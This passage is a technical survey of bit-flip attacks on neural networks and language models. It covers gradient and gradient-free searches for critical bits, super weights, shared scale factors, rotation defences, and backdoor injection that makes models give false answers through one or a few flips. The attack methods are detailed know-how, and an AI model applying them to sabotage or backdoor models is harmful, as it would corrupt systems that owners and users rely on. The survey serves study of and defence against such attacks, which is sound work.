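With these odds, an attacker who can aim at top exponent bits has a fair chance of success without looking at the weights. A gradient makes success almost certain. Levy and colleagues worked out that the slope of a weight with respect to its top exponent bit is proportional to the weight itself. The attacker can therefore rank all the weights by

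$$\left| w \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

after a single pass through the network and back, and flip the top exponent bit of the highest-ranked weight whose flip should raise the loss. One such flip cost their VGG network 82% of its accuracy and a small 50,000-weight network 87%. (With ten digits to choose from, a loss of 90% amounts to guessing.) On the small network, testing every top exponent bit in turn gave a loss of 88%, barely more.

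The score is a very poor estimate of the damage, since the flip multiplies a typical weight by $2^{128}$. It still works because the gradient only has to identify a weight that matters and the right direction to change it.

In their tests, a single random flip of a top exponent bit did no measurable harm to either network in 15 trials, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Even at the lowest vulnerable share that Hong and colleagues found, 15 harmless flips in a row should happen less than once in 2,000 attempts. Either the share varies more between networks than Hong and colleagues' sample suggested, or the two tests differed in some important detail.

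Quantization removes most of this danger. Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable weights in an 8-bit version of one digit-recognition network. A flipped 8-bit weight is one of hundreds or thousands that feed a neuron, and it stays roughly within the layer's original range, so its contribution remains on the usual scale for later layers. To ruin the network, an attacker usually needs several flips whose effects reinforce one another. Random flips seldom do that, which is why quantized networks seemed to require a search for the right bits.

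### Picking weights by size

In 2019, Hong and colleagues found that flipping the sign of a single weight did not severely damage a network. They reasoned that a sign flip changes a typical weight by at most 2. However, they tested only one flip at a time, and on the ImageNet networks they tested only the top exponent bit.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) showed that flipping the signs of a few well-chosen weights can ruin a network. In its method, Deep Neural Lesion, the attacker flips the signs of the weights that are largest in absolute value in the first ten layers. In convolutional networks, the attacker flips at most one weight in each kernel, a small grid of weights that detects a pattern such as an edge. The attacker needs no images or gradients and never has to run the network.

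Ten such flips reduced the accuracy of 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers by more than 60%. Random sign flips had far less effect, and in many of the networks even 100,000 of them did not consistently lower accuracy.

The curvature argument from the previous section suggests why size is a good guide. Reversing the sign of a weight $w_i$ changes it by $-2w_i$. If the network is at a minimum, so that the gradient is zero, the loss rises by approximately

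$$\tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} (2w_i)^2 = 2 H_{ii} w_i^2$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along that one weight. If the curvature is similar throughout a layer, flipping the sign of a weight of 0.5 does 100 times as much harm as flipping that of a weight of 0.05. Engineers have long used similar reasoning to prune networks, deleting the weights whose removal should do the least harm. The formula is only a rough guide for an attack, because $2w_i$ is not a small change and the effects of several flips can interact.

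Bit flips in the same kernel interact strongly. In the image classifier MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in the same kernel as an earlier one reduced that accuracy loss to 47%, whereas a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and an edge detector works by giving them weights of opposite sign, so two sign reversals in one detector can partly cancel.

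A weight's size is a poor guide to how much damage changing it will do unless attackers also consider which layer it is in. In ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are in the late layers, and flipping the signs of the five largest removed 0.4% of the network's accuracy. Flipping the sign of just the largest weight in the first ten layers removed 94%. This agrees with what Rakin and colleagues saw in VGG16.

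Galil and colleagues also tried a version that refines the ranking using the gradient from a single random-noise input. They compared both versions against progressive bit search on networks with 8-bit weights. The table shows the number of flips and the share of the original accuracy lost.

| Network | Progressive bit search | Largest early weights | Early weights ranked by size and noise gradient |
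|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 17 flips, 99.7% | 3 flips, 99.9% | 2 flips, 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.7% | 1 flip, 99.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 flips, 90.9% | 5 flips, 99.3% | 4 flips, 99.1% |

This simple rule can beat progressive bit search, even though the search uses real images. Progressive bit search is greedy, taking the best flip it finds in each round, so it can miss a better combination. But the comparison is less clear than it looks, partly because the ResNet-50 results are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, eight flips of the largest early weights reduced that network's accuracy by only 41%.

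The number format also matters. Deep Neural Lesion negates a weight, which takes one bit flip in floating point. In two's complement, the usual format for 8-bit weights, changing 85 to −85 takes seven. Flipping the top bit in that format also changes every weight by the same magnitude, so the argument for choosing large weights no longer applies. The low flip counts for 8-bit networks therefore hold only for hardware that stores the sign separately.

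An experiment by Galil and colleagues gives better evidence that ranking by size and searching by gradient find many of the same weights. They protected the 1% of weights their method ranked highest, then ran progressive bit search with up to ten flips. The average loss of accuracy fell from 89% to zero in ResNet-18 and from 94% to 1.3% in ResNet-50. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44%, so in some networks the search also finds harmful flips in weights that the ranking by size misses.

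Galil and colleagues also compared sign flips with exponent flips, using ten flips in each of 11 floating-point image classifiers. Sign flips did more damage in six networks, exponent flips did more in four, and the two were nearly tied in one. The differences were often large. EfficientNet-B0 lost 96% of its accuracy to sign flips and 37% to exponent flips, while ResNet-18 lost 71% to sign flips and 99.9% to exponent flips. Choosing large weights may weaken the exponent attack, because the top exponent bit of any weight of 2 or more is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight almost to nothing. In large language models, exponent flips did more damage.

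### The parts that quantization leaves out

A network described as 8-bit usually contains some numbers with more bits. When Abumandour flipped the bits of quantized networks one at a time, almost every flip was harmless, but a few narrow stretches of memory were full of bits that ruined the network when flipped. These stretches held mostly biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. A chip multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits to avoid overflow, and engineers commonly store the biases in 32 bits to match. Biases take up little space, so shrinking them would save little memory.

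Abumandour used this observation to build an attack that flips random bits within those stretches. The attack typically needed 14 flips to reduce the image classifier DenseNet121 to guessing. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, developed the attack further and explained why such flips do so much damage. A flip can change a 32-bit bias by up to about two billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit weight. The bias's steps are smaller, but not by nearly enough to offset this. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position in the image, so flipping one of its higher bits pushes a whole channel of signals to its limit, whatever the input.

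In their ResNet-18, a random flip in one of these high-precision arrays typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. The 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits in the six convolutional networks they tested, so tests that flip random bits across the whole memory nearly always hit harmless ones and make quantized networks look safer than they are.

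The attacker in this case needs to know the network's architecture, which shows where the high-precision arrays are, but not its weights' values. Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in these arrays. On each of the six networks, at least 89.8% of runs needed no more than 32 flips to reduce accuracy to that of always guessing the most common class. Progressive bit search reached that level on four of the networks in 6 to 19 flips. On the same four, the typical successful random-flip run needed two to four.

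Clipping each layer's signals to their normal range is a common defence, but it did not lower the attack's success rate. The 8-bit arithmetic already clips the signals at nearly the same limits, and further clipping does not correct a channel stuck at its limit.

Gradient searches remain useful where no such shortcut applies. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Simple flips in their 8-bit weights left the robots' actions almost unchanged. Flips chosen by a search that scored each bit by its gradient times the size of the change, much as Rakin and colleagues did in 2019, reduced the robots' task success to zero. The number of flips required varied about a hundredfold between architectures.

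### What does success without gradients show?

Attacks that don't use gradients show that some harmful changes are easy to find, even though random trials almost never hit them. An attacker can recognize the weak points by their size, their position or the number of bits they occupy. A steep direction in weight space sometimes runs along a single weight in an early layer, rather than combining millions of weights in a way that only a gradient can reveal.

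These attacks exploit two different weaknesses. Exponent flips and flips in 32-bit biases work mainly because the number format allows values far outside the range that occurred in training, so they reveal little about the parameter values that training might plausibly reach. Sign flips are more informative because the network fails even though the altered weight keeps its size. It fails because its later layers have learned to depend on a few early weights having the right sign.

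Even so, a sign flip is very different from a training step. It moves a large weight across zero in one jump, while gradient descent would have to get there gradually, going uphill wherever the loss rose along the way.

Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned each of their six networks for 50 passes through the data and flipped up to four bits in the high-precision arrays before each pass. Four of the networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 regained part of their accuracy between flips because ordinary training repaired some of the damage, though usually more slowly than the attackers added to it. Accuracy fell to chance in 92% of the ResNet-18 runs and 44% of the ResNet-50 runs.

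## Why can one flipped bit break a large language model?

Nearly all of the billions of weights in a language model matter little individually, but flipping one bit in the wrong weight can break the model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, stored Llama-2-7B in 8-bit weights and flipped about 15.5 million random bits at once in each of 1,000 trials. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, was about 5 before any damage and stayed below 100 in all but one trial. But one particular flip, made on its own, raised it to about 21,800.

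Redundancy protects the model when a typical weight is corrupted, but an attacker needs only one bit whose flip breaks it. The random trials allow a rough estimate of how many such bits there are. Each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, and 1 trial in 1,000 failed. If a single dangerous bit is enough to ruin a trial, the model has about 0.001/0.0003, or three, dangerous bits among some 50 billion. The same estimate gives over 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 3.4% of the trials failed.

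### Finding the bit

*SBFA* allows only flips that keep a weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. As in progressive bit search, the attacker multiplies the weight's gradient, here computed on 200 example questions, by the change a flip would make. The weight's impact score is the largest absolute value of this product among the allowed flips. For example, suppose a weight is 0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest change an allowed flip can make to this weight.

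To save time, the attacker skips nearly all of the 14 billion scores. No allowed change to a weight can exceed the layer's range, which is 2 in this example. The attacker goes through each layer's weights from the largest gradient to the smallest, keeping a list of the 100 best scores found so far. Once the gradient times the range falls below the lowest score on the list, no remaining weight in that layer can qualify. For Qwen3-14B, this left 15,569 scores to compute. The score doesn't show whether a flip would raise or lower the loss, so the attacker then tests all 100 candidates. The whole search took 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

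The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, for models in BF16 (a 16-bit floating-point format) and in 8-bit form. In the 8-bit tests, the attacker could change only the 8-bit weights. The "critical" column gives the number of the 100 candidates that could each lower the BF16 model's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | BF16, before and after one flip | Critical | 8-bit, before and after | Flips in 8-bit |
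|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 53 | 48% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 15 | 71% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 8 | 63% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 38 | 67% → 5% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% → 0% | 52 | 69% → 0% | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% → 0% | 22 | 64% → 4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 40 | 79% → 8% | 1 |

These are the best of three runs, each scored on 100 questions, but the collapse is far too large to be due to chance. A score of zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that the models stopped giving valid answers. They still retained some knowledge. The flips chosen on MMLU left Llama-3.1-8B at 32% and Qwen3-8B at 41% on ARC-Easy, a science test usually scored by which of the offered answers the model assigns the highest probability.

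The critical bits cluster in certain layers, which differ between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, many are in the second layer's down-projection, the matrix that shrinks the signal back to its normal width at the end of the layer's feed-forward part. When the search excluded that matrix, it still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the first layer's down-projection, so protecting one matrix is not enough. Gemma's critical bits are around layers 11 to 17. The search tests only 100 candidates, so there may be more critical bits than it found.

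### Does one bit decide how a model fails?

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that different bits cause different kinds of failure. They searched quantized Qwen and DeepSeek models in the GGUF format, which stores a whole model in one file. They measure a bit's sensitivity by how far flipping it shifts the model's next-word probabilities, averaged over many inputs. They estimate this by sampling and keep the top 0.01% of bits. They then use a gradient test and 100 trigger questions to narrow these to about 1,000, and a final ranking to pick five bits for each of three failures: false statements, weak reasoning and harmful content.

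Yan and colleagues chose the 0.01% as a cut-off, so it does not measure how common dangerous bits are. Flips in the file's header or metadata stopped the model from working at all, but that is not evidence about the network itself. Among the weights, flips in the attention layers produced harmful content most often (82%), and flips in the word embeddings produced false statements most often (72%). The results table links weak reasoning mainly to the feed-forward layers, but the text attributes it to the output layer.

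The flips selected for harmful content produced it in 91% of samples, including the reply "humans should be exterminated". But they also cut average accuracy to 5%, compared with 57% for random flips. A model with accuracy that low is broken in general, which fits poorly with the idea that the flip specifically made it malicious. The search had also kept only bits that had led to a harmful answer at least once. The set-up also mentions units of 500 flips, so it is unclear how much damage a single flip caused. The comparison with random flips is good evidence that some bits matter far more than others, but the case for three distinct kinds of failure is weak.

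### Larger models are not reliably safer

Evidence on whether size protects a model is mixed. Yan and colleagues report that it does. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 4.8% and one with 70 billion scored 58.4%, but 5,000 flips are a 47 times smaller share of the larger model. When Liu and Chen flipped the same share of bits in two models of one family, the larger Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials and Qwen2.5-0.5B in 0.2%. The counts of critical bits in the table above do not rise or fall steadily with size.

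In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in 8-bit weights, using five methods to pick 64 candidates each. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, was the most resistant. AttentionBreaker, which combines gradients with an evolutionary search, found 62 flips out of 64 that each reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half. It found none in Gemma, though progressive bit search found three.

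*SANAI* (2026) reports that unprotected models of every size performed no better than chance at much higher rates of random error, from 1% to 8% of bits. Size helped only once error-correcting codes had repaired much of the damage. Protected models with 7 to 13 billion weights were unaffected even at 8%, while the two smallest got much worse.

### Wrong answers in readable sentences

Most of these attacks turn the model's output into gibberish, which its owner would notice. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, looked for flips that make the answers wrong but keep them readable. The usual approach of raising the loss on correct text cannot do this, because perplexity is the exponential of that loss and rises with it. Xu and colleagues instead take the model's original answers to two simple questions, pick out the content words (such as "Everest" and "Himalayas") and choose flips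 that lower

$$\Big(\sum_i \sum_{t \in K} p(t \mid x, i)\Big)^2 + \text{perplexity}$$

The first term adds up the probability of the content words $K$ at every position $i$ in the answer to question $x$. The second penalizes unnatural text.

The attack flipped 50 bits in each 8-bit model and 100 in each 4-bit model, though for Llama-3.1-8B most of the harm came within the first 20 flips in the 8-bit version and the first 40 in the 4-bit version. The 8-bit Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 65.7% to 7.6%, while GPT-4o's rating of how natural its text sounded fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100. When asked for the tallest mountain, the attacked model named Mauna Kea. Without the perplexity term, its mathematics score fell to zero and its naturalness rating to 8.5.

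The rating makes the attack look more successful than it is, because Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be lenient and to ignore coherence. Under their instructions, meaningless text can score in the 60s as long as some phrases are recognizable. Other models started higher and dropped further, with DeepSeek's 14-billion-weight model falling from 91 to 61. The damaged models are better described as readable than as convincing. Even so, wrecking a model while keeping its sentences intact takes about 20 flips, compared with one flip to wreck it without that constraint.

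### How one number reaches the whole model

A transformer, the design behind these models, keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer computes a result from the list and adds it back. Because layers only add to the list, an enormous value written early on stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Normalization then spreads the harm. Before a layer reads the stream, it divides every entry by their root mean square:

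$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Suppose there are $d$ = 4,096 entries of size 1, and a flip turns one of them into a million. The root mean square becomes about 15,600. Dividing by it makes the giant entry 64 and all the others about 0.00006, so the layer receives practically the same list whatever the question was. A value of $10^{30}$ would give the same result. Even a value of 640 shrinks the other entries to about a tenth of their size.

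A model in this state should give the same output for every input, and Wang and colleagues observed something close to that in Llama-2-7B. Of the 64 flips AttentionBreaker picked, 53 made the model start more than half its answers with the same token, often a line break.

Healthy models also contain giant activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a few nearly constant entries, mostly at the first token or at punctuation, which help steer attention. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they appear abruptly in one layer, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the residual stream carries them through the middle layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found peaks from about 1,400 to 3,800 in small Llama-style models, largely unrelated to how well the models predicted text. A giant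 entry at the first token is harmless because that token has little content to lose, but the same entry at every token would be harmful.

These outliers also amplify small errors. If a weight changes by $\Delta w$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta w$ times the input that the weight multiplies. In the small model OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found one input of about 6 among neighbours below 0.2. Changing a weight by 0.5 shifts the output by about 3 if the weight multiplies the outlier, but by at most 0.1 if it multiplies a neighbour. Liu and Chen also traced three single-bit flips that each ruined a model, one in OPT-125M, one in Llama-2-7B and one in Qwen2.5-7B. In the two larger models, the flipped weight multiplied the largest of several thousand inputs to its layer. In OPT-125M, it multiplied the second largest of 768.

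### Super weights

Research on compression uncovered the best-known single points of failure. Apple's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that setting one weight to zero can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. These "super weights" are usually in an early down-projection. Removing thousands of other outliers, some of them larger, did little harm. A super weight produces a giant activation that persists through the residual stream and makes filler words such as "the" less likely. Without the super weight, filler words become more likely at the expense of meaningful ones.

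*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test using known super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, though accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73% to 61%. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 texts tested, so the weak points do not depend on the input. Removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that ranking by size alone picked almost no damaging 8-bit flips. Choosing the largest early weights, which worked well for Galil and colleagues on image classifiers, is a poor way to find the vulnerable weights in language models.

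Subramanian and colleagues also trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions, updating only its 100 largest weights. The training loss fell, but accuracy on new questions dropped from 61% to 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections instead raised accuracy to 64%.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. This design does not always protect a model from damage to a few weights. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) found super weights in only one of four such models, Qwen3-MoE, where they appeared in three experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of experts with a pivotal role. Galil and colleagues reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's score from 78% to zero by flipping the signs of two weights in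 different experts.

### Shared scale factors

The scale factor shared by many quantized weights is another weak point. If a group of weights has a 16-bit floating-point scale of 0.005, flipping the scale's top exponent bit raises it to about 328. Every weight in the group becomes 65,536 times larger, even though the stored integers haven't changed. Newer compression formats can spread errors in a similar way. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that generates eight weights at a time from a short seed, so a wrong bit in the seed alters several weights.

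The scale also determines how much a bit flip can change an ordinary 8-bit weight. Wang and colleagues used one scale per matrix, so a single outlier increases the step size for every weight in that matrix. Liu and Chen used a separate scale for each of the matrix's outputs, so a flip usually changes a weight less. That may be why Wang and colleagues found 61 flips in Llama-2-7B that raised perplexity above 1,000, while Liu and Chen's random trials suggest only about three dangerous bits.

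Even untargeted rounding errors can affect sensitive weights. Ren and colleagues compressed Llama-2-7B with an existing seed-based method and found that 30% of the added loss came from errors in one column of weights, the one that multiplies the network's largest activation.

### Fragile arithmetic or a fragile function?

One flipped bit can break a language model, as it can an image classifier, either because the number format lets the flip produce an enormous value or because the function the network has learned is fragile. An altered value far outside the normal range suggests that the number format is the cause, while one within that range suggests that the learned function is.

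| Change | Altered value | What is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit of a typical floating-point weight | astronomically large | arithmetic |
| Top exponent bit of a shared scale | whole group thousands of times too large | arithmetic |
| *SBFA*, one flip | within the layer's range | learned function |
| Liu and Chen, one 8-bit flip | at most 128 steps away | learned function |
| Xu and colleagues, 50 8-bit flips | at most 128 steps away each | learned function |
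| Galil and colleagues, two sign flips | same size, opposite sign | learned function |
| Yu and colleagues, one weight removed | zero | learned function |

Yan and colleagues sort their flips by behaviour and not by the size of the altered value, so their results could support either claim.

A flipped weight can grow a lot and still be "within range", because the range includes the layer's outliers. In BF16, one exponent flip can turn 0.002 into 0.512, a 256-fold increase that is still within range if the layer's largest weight is 1. Sign flips and removed super weights are cleaner evidence because neither increases a weight's magnitude.

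Clipping weights to their layer's range would remove the extremely large values. It would not stop flips that keep a weight within that range, and a clipped weight would still be at the edge of the range, which may be enough to break the model if the weight is critical. Clipping the activations between layers could catch more errors, but the limits would have to allow the very large activations that healthy models use, and an upper limit cannot restore an activation that disappears when its super weight is lost.

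Liu and Chen tried a different defence, which also clarifies what kind of fragility this is. They rotate the inputs to each layer with a matrix $Q$ and rotate the weights to match:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

Rotation leaves the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding, but it spreads the outlier input over many entries. On unprotected models, progressive bit search pushed perplexity above 100 within 2 to 18 flips. On six of the eight rotated models, 100 flips did not push perplexity that high.

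The harmful change still exists after the rotation. Liu and Chen reproduced the harmful flip in the rotated Llama-2-7B, raising perplexity to about 29,000, but they had to change 12,197 bits instead of one. A rotation preserves lengths, so the harmful change has the same length as before, apart from rounding. The rotation therefore makes the model much safer against an attacker who can flip only a few bits, but not against a process that can change all the weights slightly at once.

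## Can a few weight changes hijack a network without breaking it?

To hijack a network, an attacker must keep it working on ordinary inputs while making it do something else on chosen inputs. Wrecking the network only requires raising its loss, but the owner will probably notice the damage. Hijacking is more informative about ordinary training because of how gradient descent responds to it. Gradient descent would tend to undo a change that wrecks the network, since that change raises the training loss. But a hijack can be loss-neutral, meaning that the loss on ordinary data stays about the same, and gradient descent then hardly pushes the weights away from the harmful setting.

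### Two losses and a budget

An attacker can look for a hijack by searching, within a budget, for the change $v$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(w+v) + \lambda\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(w+v)$$

The attack loss measures how far the network is from doing what the attacker wants on the chosen inputs, such as labelling every photo with a black square in the corner as a dog. The ordinary loss measures how much worse the network has become on normal inputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. If $\lambda$ is zero, a network that labels every photo as a dog solves the problem perfectly, while if $\lambda$ is enormous, it is best to leave the network unchanged. The budget keeps the hijacked weights close to the original ones. Without it, the attacker could train a new network to do both jobs, which wouldn't show whether a hijacked network exists near the original.

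A little calculus shows why the ordinary loss is often a weak obstacle. At a minimum its slope is zero, but the attack loss played no part in training and will generally have a slope there. A short move of length $e$ can therefore lower the attack loss in proportion to $e$ while raising the ordinary loss only in proportion to $e^2$. Let $a_i$ be the slope of the attack loss along the Hessian's $i$-th direction, and $h_i$ the curvature of the ordinary loss along it. If we ignore the budget and the curvature of the attack loss, the sum is smallest when the move along each direction is

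$$v_i = -\frac{a_i}{\lambda h_i}$$

In the earlier example of a network at a minimum, one direction had a curvature of 1,000 and the other 999 had a curvature of 0.1. If the attack loss slopes equally along all of them, the hijacker moves 10,000 times as far along each flat direction as along the steep one. The flat directions that let a network tolerate random changes therefore also let a hijacker change the weights without doing much damage. Someone who wants to wreck the network moves along the steep direction instead.

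### A small change to every weight

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, minimized this kind of sum for trained networks, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to any one weight. They copied every training example, added a trigger to the copy and gave it the label they wanted. They ran gradient descent from the trained weights with $\lambda$ set to 1, and after each step they moved any weight that had changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. Their ordinary loss compared the network's predictions with the original network's instead of with the true labels, so it discouraged any change in normal behaviour.

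They tested this on three ResNet image classifiers with 20, 32 and 56 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a square of 25 pixels set to zero in the lower right corner, and the target label was "dog". In the table, "success" is the share of triggered test images that the network labelled as dogs, which would be about 10% without a backdoor.

| Network | Original accuracy | $\epsilon$ = 0.002: accuracy, success | $\epsilon$ = 0.005: accuracy, success | $\epsilon$ = 0.01: accuracy, success |
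|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.5% | 86.8%, 18.1% | 87.3%, 90.6% | 89.8%, 99.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 88.3%, 36.8% | 90.4%, 99.4% | 91.5%, 99.96% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.3% | 89.3%, 75.4% | 92.0%, 99.9% | 92.2%, 99.99% |

When each weight can change by at most 0.01, the backdoor works almost every time and lowers accuracy by less than two points. Random changes of 0.01 to every weight lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 discussed earlier by 19 points. The comparison is rough because the networks are different and many of the hijacked weights moved by less than the limit. Still, it fits the idea that an attacker can avoid the steep directions that random noise partly follows.

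A tighter limit on weight changes makes a hijack easier to notice. All three networks were least accurate at the smallest limit, where the backdoor was also weakest. Garg and colleagues suspect that when the weights can change only slightly, the search finds values that serve the backdoor at the expense of accuracy. A hijack that is harder to notice needs slightly larger changes, but at a limit of 0.005, the length of the whole change was still only 4% to 6% of the length of the original weight vector.

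The method also worked on text. Garg and colleagues trained two kinds of small classifier on three tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and activated the backdoor by putting the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence. With a limit of 0.01, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to 92–100% of triggered sentences. The effect on ordinary accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.5. When they raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000 in one of these networks, ordinary accuracy rose towards its original level and the backdoor weakened, as expected from the objective.

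### From hundreds of flips to one

Bit flips are a cruder tool, because the attacker cannot adjust millions of weights slightly to compensate for side effects. In *ProFlip* (2021), Chen, Fu and colleagues made up for this by designing the trigger to suit the network. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker finds the neurons feeding the last layer that do most to push the network towards the target label.
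2. The attacker designs a patch, covering about a tenth of the image, that strongly activates those neurons.
3. The attacker searches for bit flips one weight at a time, looking for those that strengthen the patch's effect without doing much harm to ordinary accuracy.

In four 8-bit image classifiers, flipping 12 to 20 bits gave success rates between 94% and 98% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.3 points. An earlier method, TBT, needed 413 to 568 flips. But much of the effect came from the patch, which fooled the networks on 44% to 85% of images before any bit flips.

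*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that hijacks a network stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers by flipping one bit. It targets the last layer, where each label's score is a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. Flipping a weight's top exponent bit would ruin the network, but flipping a lower exponent bit can turn a small positive weight into one between 1 and 2, which is large for this layer though not extreme. The attacker picks such a weight, then uses gradient descent to design a faint pattern that strongly activates the feature the weight multiplies.

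The attack depends on both the changed weight and the pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose the flip raises the weight from 0.1 to 1.6, and its feature is about 0.1 on ordinary images. The flip then adds only about 0.15 to the target label's score on those images, which is seldom enough to change the answer. If the pattern raises the feature to 10, the weight contributes 16 to the score, compared with 1 before the flip.

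Li and colleagues tested the pattern and the flip separately and together. The last three columns give the share of images that the network assigned to the target label.

| Network and images | Original accuracy | Points of accuracy lost | Pattern only | Flip only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 99.96% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 90.85% | 0.16 | 4.6% | 3.3% | 99.35% |
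| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 99.93% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 81.07% | 0.003 | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% |

With only the flip or only the pattern, the success rate stays close to chance. This is stronger evidence about the weights than ProFlip's, because the pattern does little without the flip. Li and colleagues also searched for the best fixed pattern to use against an unaltered network, and it succeeded on only 29% to 56% of images.

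The near-perfect success rates partly reflect selection. Li and colleagues kept only combinations of weight and pattern that worked on all 1,024 sample images and reduced accuracy by at most 0.1%. These combinations also worked on new test images, but the average success rates do not show how many weights would work. In the CIFAR-10 network, 789 of the last layer's 5,120 weights had a suitable bit pattern, with at least 69 for every label, though some of these weights may not meet the other requirements.

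Further training did not reliably protect the networks. Li and colleagues trained the clean networks for five more passes through the data, then tried the attacks planned for the old weights, allowing themselves to flip a different exponent bit of the same weight. The average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 13%, but the most successful attack on each of the four networks still worked at least 98.9% of the time.

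A single bit flip can also plant a backdoor in a quantized network. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% on quantized networks, with no loss of accuracy on average. All these searches find the bit an attacker would like to flip, but that flip is often impossible in real memory, so *ROBBIN* (2026) designs backdoors around the faults of a given memory chip.

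### False answers from a language model

Language models give an attacker a different target, because the "trigger" can be an ordinary question. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, chose flips that make a model answer two questions wrongly: who the first president of the United States was, and which mountain is the highest. Their attack loss looks only at the words of the false answer:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in K} \log p(y_i \mid x, i)$$

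Here $K$ is the set of positions where the words of the false answer should appear, $N$ is the number of these positions, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the desired word $y_i$ at position $i$ for question $x$. In each round, the attacker picks 100 candidate flips as in *SBFA* and tries each one. The attacker then keeps the flip that best balances helping the false answer against harming performance on unrelated material. For two of the three models, the unrelated material was the MMLU exam questions.

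In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues changed only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into word scores. The table shows how many flips they needed and how well the altered models did on other tasks, with 8-bit results before BF16 results.

| Model | Flips | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading (DROP) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 / 3 | 81% / 85% | 76 / 71 | 48% / 52% |
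| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 / 7 | 65% / 68% | 62 / 67 | 52% / 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 / 14 | 65% / 75% | 56 / 54 | 36% / 37% |

Guo and colleagues give no scores from before the attack, so the side effects are hard to judge. Xu and colleagues measured the undamaged 8-bit Llama at 65.7% on the same mathematics problems, which suggests that 13 flips did little harm to its mathematics performance, though the two teams may have run the test differently. The other scores have no baseline for comparison. The models clearly still work, but the evidence is too weak to call them "almost unaffected".

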